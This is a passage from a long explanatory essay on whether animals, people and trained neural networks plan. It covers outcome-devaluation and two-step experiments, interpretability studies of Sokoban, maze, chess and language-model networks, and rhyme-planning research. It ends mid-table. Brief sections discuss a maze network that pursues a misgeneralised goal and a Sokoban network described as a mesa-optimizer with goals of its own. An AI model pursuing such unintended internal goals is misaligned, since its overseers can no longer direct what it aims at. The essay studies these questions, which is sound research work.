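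Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, apply the same distinction to Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats. In latent learning, a rat explores a maze without reward and then discovers food there. A successor agent could then take the short route to the food at once. In a detour task, a barrier blocks the usual route, and the basic successor agent fails because its predictions still include the blocked passage. Russek and colleagues also propose agents that correct their stored predictions between choices by replaying past experience. Such an agent could take the detour on its first attempt without working anything out at the fork. We therefore can't infer from behaviour at the fork when an agent did its computing, which matters if we define planning as something that happens at the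 time of choice.

People may rely partly on stored predictions too. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a simple test in which participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. The experimenter then shows only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and asks which starting picture the participants prefer. Musial and colleagues used a harder version with 520 people who drank alcohol. These participants learned the best of four paths through ten places, then saw changes only in the later places. A successor representation based on roughly random wandering was the most likely explanation for their choices, which did not fit planning, cached values or a mixture of the two. However, a planner that learned about rewards faster than about paths might also have produced the results. Both heavy and light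 drinkers seemed to rely less on this strategy, and more on cached values, in a virtual bar than in a virtual apartment.

### Making the food worthless

Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed the outcome devaluation test in the early 1980s. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe a version with two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. After training, the experimenter devalues one flavour away from the levers, for example by making the animal ill after it eats that flavour. The animal can then press either lever, but neither delivers pellets. It should favour the lever for the flavour it still likes if its pressing depends on the outcome it expects, but press both as before if it relies on cached values. The second lever is a control, since illness or the lack of pellets might make the animal press both levers less.

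The test has to run without food so that it shows what an animal can do with what it already knows. If presses produced food, a cached-value agent could learn from the result of each one. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats when no pellets came, but less than them once the pellets returned.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had become averse to their food kept pressing the lever in the unrewarded test, but they went to the food tray less often than the control rats. Their brains must have registered somehow that the food was bad, yet this did not affect their lever pressing.

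Psychologists usually call behaviour "goal-directed" only if it passes the devaluation test, which is a narrower use of the term than the one here. "Outcome-sensitive" is a clearer term for what the test measures.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran the test on mice whose heads were held still, so that researchers could later use the same set-up to record from individual brain cells. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the main phase of training, a drink became available about every 30 seconds on average, and the next press delivered it. One group trained this way for two days and the other for seven. Before each ten-minute test, the mice had 45 minutes of unlimited access to either the flavour they had worked for or the other one.

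Of 27 mice, those with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for (p < 0.0001), while those with seven days showed no detectable difference (p = 0.63). In a second test, a drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the wait, so a mouse could get the most drinks by not pressing. The mice with more training pressed more during the hour and got fewer drinks, and they still pressed more a day later. Even a cached-value agent would eventually learn to stop, so these mice were more rigid than the agent at the fork, at least over that hour.

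The team then temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to habits. Mice with seven days of training became outcome-sensitive again and also pressed less in the second test. Control mice received the same drug but lacked the receptor that let it silence the cells, and they kept pressing. The silenced mice had not relearned what the lever did, so they must have kept the information about the outcome while the habit controlled their behaviour. This supports the idea that one animal can have both a represented goal and a stored policy, and that either can control its behaviour at different times.

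Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats still pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk it beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions. The reward schedule may partly explain this. The rats' rewards depended on how many times they pressed, whereas the mice's depended mainly on time, and psychologists have long found that time-based schedules encourage habits.

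The successor agent would pass the devaluation test as easily as a planner, but failing the test is still informative, as long as the outcome really has lost its value.

### Why people are hard to classify

That condition is difficult to meet with people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of practice cut back. Several attempts to repeat the finding failed. Two of the later teams noticed that most participants in both groups had not cut back, and suggested that one day of practice on the task was enough to form a habit.

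In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) propose the simpler explanation that many of those participants still wanted the snack, since they could take it home instead of eating it during the test. The researchers replaced snacks with money. Their 107 participants pressed keys to collect diamonds or gold, then learned from a message that gold would now reduce their earnings. This time 66% fell into the outcome-sensitive group. The share was higher after three days of practice (40 of 52 people) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what we would expect if practice had created habits.

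In this experiment, people whose opinion of gold changed least also tended to change their pressing least. The same was true of snacks when the researchers reanalysed data from the two earlier teams. The correlations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.32, so weak devaluation explains some of the apparent habits but not most of the variation between people. The classification also wrongly counted some participants as insensitive even though they never pressed for gold in the test, because they had pressed so little beforehand that their score barely changed.

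People might also pass the test by overriding a habit when they have time to think. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility. Over six sessions, participants first learned which of two responses to give to each of four coloured buildings. Each response led to a picture of faces or a landscape. In the final test, participants had to respond exactly when a tone sounded, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after a building appeared.

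For one group of 28 people, the correct responses to two of the buildings changed. With less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64% of these trials, compared with 89% for the unchanged buildings. Old responses became much rarer when people had more time. Another group of 29 learned that one type of picture had lost its value and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. They held back on about 83% of these trials even in the shortest time window. Extra time didn't reduce slips, although it was linked to a slight decline when the researchers allowed for how often people responded to the other buildings.

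Time pressure therefore had different effects in the two tests, even though the training was the same. Withholding a response may be easier than choosing a new one in a hurry. Participants had also begun to forget which building led to which picture, and their scores on a memory test fell from 93% in the first session to 79% before the final one. Someone who misremembers the pairing can pursue the right outcome and still appear to act out of habit. The study also had no group with little training, so we can't tell how many of the fast errors came from practice.

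### The two-step task

The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, is another popular test that tries to separate planning from cached values, but without making any outcome unpleasant. Participants first choose between two actions, A and B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but on 30% of trials the destinations are reversed. In either state, participants make a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift between 25% and 75%, so participants always have more to learn.

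Rare transitions best distinguish planners from simple model-free agents. Suppose a participant picks A, ends up in b by chance, and receives a reward there. A simple model-free agent raises its number for A and becomes more likely to pick A again. A planner raises its estimate of b and becomes more likely to pick B, the usual route to b. Researchers therefore check whether participants are more likely to repeat their choice when a reward follows a common transition, but more likely to switch when it follows a rare one.

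Most groups of people show a mixture of model-free and model-based choice. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, participants averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based).

The original task gives people little reason to plan. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a planner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) found the same lack of advantage across a wide range of settings. When they redesigned the task so that planning won more rewards, people planned more. A low planning score on the original task may therefore mean only that planning wasn't worth the effort.

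### When a stored policy looks like planning

Akam and colleagues also simulated a simpler version of the task, in which planning did increase rewards. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each second state offered only one action. One state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the simple model-free agent on 59.4%. But in this version the model-free agent also showed the pattern that researchers had taken as a sign of planning.

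This happens because of events before each trial. If state a is currently the better one, then 80% of A choices but only 20% of B choices end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one. A model-free agent tends to pick A when its stored value for A is already much higher than its value for B, and it will then probably pick A again whatever happens. When researchers sort the trials by transition and reward, the agent seems to be responding to the transition, although it keeps no record of transitions. Akam and colleagues tested another team's correction, which accounts for whether each choice was the better one at the time. The correction removed the false pattern from the model-free agent and left a real but smaller one in the planner.

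The correction does not catch an agent that has learned a cleverer habit. One of Akam and colleagues' agents treats the place of the last reward as a cue, and learns these responses by trial and error:

- after a reward in a, choose A;
- after a reward in b, choose B;
- after no reward in a, choose B;
- after no reward in b, choose A.

Like a planner, this agent picks B after a rare transition to b brings a reward, but it never considers where B leads. Its rules still work when a and b change places, so it doesn't need to update them. An observer can tell it from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's estimates also reflect earlier trials.

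An even more sophisticated agent keeps an estimate of which state is currently better. If it starts undecided and gets a reward in a, its estimated probability that a is better rises to 80%. After a second reward there, it rises to about 94%, allowing for a small chance that the better state has changed in between. The agent then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if a is probably better and B otherwise. It earned about as much reward as the planner and behaved almost identically. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by checking which mathematical model fitted the choices better, but they had 100,000 simulated trials per agent, whereas a typical human participant does about 200.

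This agent represents something about the current state of the world, as Li and colleagues' vacuum cleaner does with its floor plan, but it doesn't predict what its actions will lead to. Its rule is a stored policy that responds to an inferred situation. The same difficulty arises when researchers look for implicit planning in trained networks.

Planning can also be mistaken for model-free behaviour. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, discuss a proposal that people plan whole sequences of actions and then carry them out automatically, as they do when tying a shoelace. Someone who chose "left, then left" and won might repeat the sequence without having noticed which state came in between. The repeated sequence would look model-free even though it was planned. Morris and Cushman changed the rewards so that the two explanations predicted different choices, and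 found that people used both planned sequences and cached values.

Akam and colleagues suggest several remedies. Researchers can limit practice, so that participants have less chance to discover clever rules, although this also yields less data. They can record brain activity to look for differences that don't appear in behaviour. They can also occasionally reverse the transitions, so that A starts to lead mostly to b. The rule "after a reward in a, choose A" then fails, while a planner only has to relearn where the actions lead. A fixed rule could still work, but it would have to depend on a complicated combination of past rewards and transitions.

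Akam and colleagues think clever habits are unlikely to explain the results of most existing human experiments, because participants had read how the task worked and did not practise for long. But heavily practised participants still appear to plan while doing a second demanding task, which suggests that some of their apparent planning has become automatic.

### Do people plan at all?

A more radical view is that people rarely plan, especially over long periods, and mostly follow routines they have learned from others. A school leaver applies to universities because that is what people in this position do. A company founder draws up a five-year strategy because founders are supposed to have one. On this view, people whose routines happened to succeed gained status, so others copied them, and after many generations the surviving routines look purposeful. The individual has at most a tacit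 goal, because cultural selection has already fitted the behaviour to the outcome. Sceptics about planning still accept that people deal flexibly with their immediate surroundings.

A related but milder view accepts that people make and carry out plans, but treats doing so as another behaviour that a suitable context triggers. This view easily explains why someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address after work. The familiar road triggers the usual turns, and the driver starts planning again only after noticing the mistake.

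Some of the evidence supports both views. The overtrained mice kept pressing for a drink they no longer wanted, people under time pressure gave outdated responses, and drinkers in a virtual bar seemed to fall back on cached values. The cleverest simulated agent also shows that a stored rule can produce a lot of apparent foresight.

Behaviour that changes at once in an unfamiliar task is harder to explain on the radical view. No culture has a routine for pressing a particular key when a particular abstract image appears, yet most of Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' participants largely stopped pressing for gold after reading one message. Even if they were following a general routine of avoiding whatever costs money, they needed to know which key produced gold to select the right one, so the expected outcome was still guiding the action. The mice with two days of training also adjusted, and they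 had presumably not learned to do so from other mice.

These cases show choices that are sensitive to outcomes, which a successor agent could also make. *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference* provides some evidence that people predict with a model. Nearly a thousand people predicted the movements of a predator, and their average weighting towards model-based planning was 0.78 out of 1. This suggests that people can use a model of consequences, and often do, although predicting a predator's movements is different from planning one's own life.

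The radical view also conflates where a skill comes from with how it works. Children learn long division from a teacher and would probably never invent it, but they still calculate the answer. Similarly, people could learn from others to list options and imagine the result of each, and they would still be planning when they did this.

Experiments that last a few minutes or days can't settle whether people plan over years. A better test would change the consequences of a long-term routine. Suppose someone always orders a birthday cake a week ahead, then happens to hear that the bakery now needs two weeks. They will order too late if they only follow the routine, but if they work out when the cake would arrive, they will order earlier without first missing a cake.

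The milder view is easier to accept, because what triggers a computation doesn't determine whether it is planning. It also fits Kool and colleagues' finding that people plan more when planning is more useful. Some theories of planning as inference combine habit and planning in a similar way. They treat a habit as a starting probability for each action, which the agent then adjusts based on the consequences it expects.

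## Planning inside networks trained without a planner

Akam and colleagues' simulations showed that a stored rule can closely imitate planning when an observer sees only the choices. In an artificial network, researchers can also examine and change the computation behind the choices. They have done this most thoroughly for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This network is a good case of implicit planning because it works out routes for the boxes in advance, although nobody gave it a planner.

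### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its best-known version has three layers, each with 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network is recurrent, so its layers carry activity over from one move to the next. The layers run three times before each move. At each update, the number for a square depends mainly on the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, so most information spreads one square at a time. A final part turns the result into a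 probability for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

The training was model-free. In the version that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the network lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off one, and gained 10 for finishing the level. A 30-step solution that pushed four boxes onto targets and never moved one off earned 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. Training made moves more likely when they led to more reward than the network had estimated. The network was never trained to predict the next board, and no part of its design lists possible moves and compares them.

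Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects and looked for three signs of it: coping with new situations, learning from few examples, and doing better with more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, while designs that copied the structure of a planning algorithm solved at most 84%. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. Making the agent stand still for a few steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels improved its performance by about 5%, whereas a simple lookup table would gain nothing from extra time on the same board.

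The network also learned to gain extra time before pushing boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, although every step lowered its score. When it had to stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. The extra time mostly prevented premature pushes. Without it, in levels that the network solved only with extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

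### Reading and changing the plan

These signs could still come from something other than planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require that the network internally form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

The search for plans used probes trained to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. They did far better than probes given the board itself, so the information was not already plain in the input.

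When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the network's internal runs, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels a direct route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the direct route proved blocked. If the agent stood still for five steps, which allowed 15 extra internal runs, the decoded plans predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy.

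Bush and colleagues then tried to make the network carry out a different plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts in the first set of levels, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts in the second. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of attempts.

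This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which it replaced a poor plan with a better one. The test levels were also simple. On difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box movements correctly predicted pushes 50 steps ahead at least 90% of the time. Editing a planned push had the intended effect in 49% of attempts. The figure rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions, because edits often failed when the new push would leave a box stuck.

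### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then explained where the plans come from. They inspected all 96 channels and could read most of the plan directly, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box right from that square.

They labelled 59 channels as path channels, which store future movements of the boxes or the agent. The other 37 mark targets and other objects, pick out the next move, or have no clear meaning. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover later steps. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

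Suppose a box stands six squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The network first marks squares next to the box and the target. Activity in the "box right" channel then spreads right from the box, because a push to the right moves the box one square further right. It also spreads left from the target, because a box pushed right onto the target must come from the square on the target's left. After several updates the two segments meet and complete the route. The weights that spread the activity encode where a push leads, so they form part of a world model, even though nobody trained the network to predict anything about the board.

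Other weights pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. These weights are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something blocks them. If two routes leave a box in different directions, the two channels suppress each other at that square until only the stronger one is active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

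Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the weights that extend a route also carry these negative numbers back along it. This removes the last few steps and lets another route form. In one 20-by-20 level, a route growing backwards from the target turned a corner and ran into a wall. The route then faded back to an earlier junction, where a new branch grew and connected with the route from the box. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

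To check their labels, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recompute from a single view of the board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% for the path channels and by 10.5% for the others. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them, to match the number of other channels, still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

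They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move:

| What the researchers edited | Attempts in which the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes and agent together | 88.1% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Activity found by the 2024 probe for boxes | 82.5% |
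| Activity found by the 2024 probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The channels with the top score are weak evidence of planning, because they sit just before the output. The path channels are stronger evidence, since they hold moves that may be many steps away. The agent's own path channels scored lower partly because they affect its move only when it isn't pushing a box.

The most impressive check used a level of 40 by 40 squares, sixteen times the area of the boards in training. The researchers replaced the network's final part, which accepts only boards of the original size, with a small probe that read off the next move. The network still failed, because its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers knew which weights sustained the routes, and when they multiplied those weights by 1.2, the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results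 show that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

Four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and connections. The explanation still doesn't cover how the network switches between boxes, or why a small, apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

### Where is the goal?

The network stores the positions of the targets and a plan for reaching them. Nobody has found a separate state that represents the goal "all boxes on targets". That goal seems to be implicit in the weights, which start routes at boxes and targets, extend them, and stop each route when it reaches its destination.

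The four-part test gives different results for the three candidates:

| Candidate state | Present | Used | Can be wrong | Separate from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity that marks target squares | Yes | Yes, to stop routes at targets | Yes | No: it is also the record of where the targets are |
| Stored plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, as when it runs through a wall | Partly: editing the route leaves the record of the walls alone |
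| "All boxes on targets" | None found | – | – | – |

The stored plan is the best candidate for a representation of the goal, but it represents a way of reaching the goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. If the plan were the goal, we would not expect the network to return to the targets.

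The target squares look more like a goal. A defender of represented goals could point out that the pole robot also stores only a location, with no separate instruction to go there. But the pole robot stores its destination separately from its map, whereas in the Sokoban network the same activity apparently registers a target and directs boxes to it, much as in the frog's nerve cells. A person who knows the game could agree to push every box into a corner instead, but nobody has found an entry in the network that would produce this change.

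The network's preference for short routes is also implicit. The researchers set up a level with two half-built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, but when that route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter. So the plan doesn't record the 0.1-point penalty for each step. The network normally chooses short routes because it finishes building them sooner.

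Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that the strength of activity in a path channel works like a value for each push. The network's reasoning is well documented, but its goal is harder to identify because these values rank pushes and routes, not outcomes. In this respect the network resembles the scoring robot, which has no entry for the Pole.

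### A maze network and its cheese

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined the goals, rather than the plans, of a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, an example of the misdirected goals that training can produce. Three distances in each maze, such as how far away the cheese was, predicted where the network would go with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

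About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues copied the activity of these channels from one maze into another and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

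The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top right corner. Moving the actual cheese also worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

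The cheese channels pass most of the four-part test. They are active while the agent moves, they affect where it goes, and an edit can make them wrong. However, an edit that attracts the agent to an empty square may just make the network represent cheese there. As with the Sokoban targets, the experiment can't distinguish a new goal from a false belief. It also doesn't show how the network finds its way to the cheese, which the Sokoban studies later explained for their own network.

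### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move. Unlike the Sokoban network, it was trained on the results of a planner, the searches run by an earlier version, but its own design includes no search.

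The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They focused on the player's next move after the opponent's reply. On average, disrupting the network's activity at the square where that later move would end lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Disrupting the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%. One part of the network often carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. A probe could also identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

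Jenner and colleagues had followed a single line of play, so they couldn't say whether the network compared alternatives. Cruz found signs that it did (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, 2025). Disrupting squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose another. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although the fourth was hard to read. The mechanism varied a great deal with the type of position.

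Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but chose a different move by the end. The look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles. But the right moves mostly involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers weakened this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

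The chess network thus seems to contain both planning and something like a habit, and either can determine its move, much as either could control behaviour in the overtrained mice. When Sandmann and colleagues had the network estimate the chances of winning after the right move and after the move it had chosen, it rated the right move higher in 97% of the puzzles. A network can therefore contain the information needed to judge which move is better and still choose the worse one.

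### Narrow heuristics or planning?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say, with some support, that the networks have learned a collection of tricks for board games. Before anyone strengthened its weights, the Sokoban network solved zig-zag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however much time it had. Its layout also suits the game, because every channel has a place for each square. A recurrent network without that layout solved only 74% of the easiest levels.

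But a method can be narrow and still be planning. A car's navigation system plans routes, although it can't do anything else. The sceptic's description also fits poorly with how the Sokoban network fails and recovers. A network that had only memorised responses to small boards would be unlikely to solve a 40 by 40 level after some of its weights were increased by 20%. Memorisation also wouldn't explain why changing a few numbers at a wall produces a plan that goes through the wall. The network seems to work out where pushes lead on boards it has never seen and to use the results.

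It is less clear whether the network compares those results in the way planning requires. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They looked for a value attached to each plan and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. The 2025 study does show rival routes active at the same time, with one suppressing the other. This is a crude comparison that separates open routes from blocked ones and usually favours the shorter, without adding up the reward each plan would bring.

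The Sokoban network therefore plans in a simple way, though a stricter definition of planning might exclude it. Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment. Board games also make plans unusually easy to find, because each future move belongs to a particular square. Text has no such grid, so researchers have to work out where a plan might be in a language model before they can test for one.

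## Whether language models plan ahead

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In its basic training, it learns from a vast amount of text to give the actual next token a high probability. It could learn to do this with or without planning ahead. Suppose the text so far is "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word will be "an" if the noun after it is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper", so a model that selected the noun first could predict the article better. But a model might instead learn that "a" is the more common word, and select the noun only after the article.

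### Information for now and information for later

Training tries to reduce the total

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ₊₁ after reading the tokens before it. Each term concerns a single token. However, the model can look back at the results of its earlier computations, through a mechanism called attention, so what it computes at one token can reduce its errors many tokens later. Training can therefore reward preparation, even though the model only ever predicts one token at a time.

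Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's internal activity might contain information about later tokens. The model may be pre-caching, or computing something that is no use yet because it will help later. Or it may be leaving breadcrumbs, computing only what helps with the next token, which happens to help later too. To separate these, Wu and colleagues trained some models "myopically", so that errors at later tokens could not adjust the computations at earlier ones. A myopic model can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not favour pre-caching.

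They first tried an artificial task that required preparation. The model read random numbers and usually had only to repeat the latest one, but occasionally had to apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. Computing the function for each number as it arrives is much easier than computing all ten values at the end. When one position in ten required the sum, an ordinary model had an error of 0.016 and a myopic model had an error of 0.97. A model that always answered zero would have had an error of 1.26.

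On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. In a small model with GPT-2's design, myopic training raised the average loss from 3.28 to 3.40, so the model typically gave the correct token about 11% less probability. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, which corresponds to about 87% less probability. The small model therefore relied heavily on earlier text but did little to prepare for later text. The increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model in the study, which had 2.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

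In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger increase in loss, from 2.53 to 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories. The myopic models still learned simple grammar about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers then erased features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a particular kind of text, in Google's open model Gemma 2 and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also fitted a simple formula that predicted a token a few places ahead from the model's present activity. The formula relied less on features that mainly affected later tokens than on features that helped predict the next one. Rofin and colleagues concluded that this kind of look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

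That conclusion may go too far, because a plan can also be useful immediately. If a model has already selected "accountant", this helps it predict "an" as the next word. The feature for "accountant" would then count as helping with the current prediction, even though it is what we would expect to find in a model that plans. How far ahead the computation reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before a model's first output mostly concerned the next few tokens when the task was to follow a grammar, but reached much further ahead in path-finding problems.

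### Aiming at a word

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning in language models into two parts. In forward planning, an internal state that stands for a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same state also causes the model to write words that lead up to it. For example, a model may have a state for "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and erasing that state may stop it from naming Austin. The model would still write "is" next without that state, so this would be forward planning only.

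Neither part requires the model to compare what different words would lead to, so a model could do both without planning in the strict sense. The two parts are closer to a test of whether the model represents a goal, which here is the later word.

The best-known example comes from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2025 gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the wording before the rhyme. When they inserted a planned word into 25 other poems, the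 model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

### Three studies of couplets

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, note that this evidence came from a few examples in a model that outsiders can't inspect. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each of ten rhyme groups, such as words ending in "-ight", they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 lines of verse. To steer the model from one rhyme to another, they added the difference between the two averages to its activity at the last word of a couplet's first line. This worked in every model, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. One version of Gemma 2 would normally have ended a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing".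 Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. Even with no rhyme to match, every model chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made such a word more likely. In lines written under steering, the effect was about as strong for the new rhyme. The researchers found similar results with questions. When they steered an answer from a noun like "eye" to one like "heart", the models also wrote "an" less often and "a" more often.

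Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. In that model, features for words like "accountant" were active before the article, and erasing them made "an" less likely. Smaller models that had wrongly written "a" did much better when the researchers made the same features five times stronger. Some models could compute that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests they had the information but did not use it in time.

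Their results for couplets were mostly negative. The models usually showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line, and they retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second. When the researchers steered the models by weakening the features for that sound and strengthening those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not suit the new rhyme any better. With the steering still on, the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original words as from the changed ones.

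In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where a model stores the coming rhyme and whether it uses what is stored there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyme much more accurately at the line break than at the word after it. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

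They then copied in activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Doing this at the line break produced the other rhyme in 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), but almost never in any other model. Doing it at the last word of the first line worked in most models, so those models apparently read the rhyme from that word whenever they needed it. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, components that move information between tokens, carried most of the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The copying experiment used only five pairs of couplets.

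| Study | New rhyme after changes at the end of the first line | Effect at the line break alone | Do the preceding words suit the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
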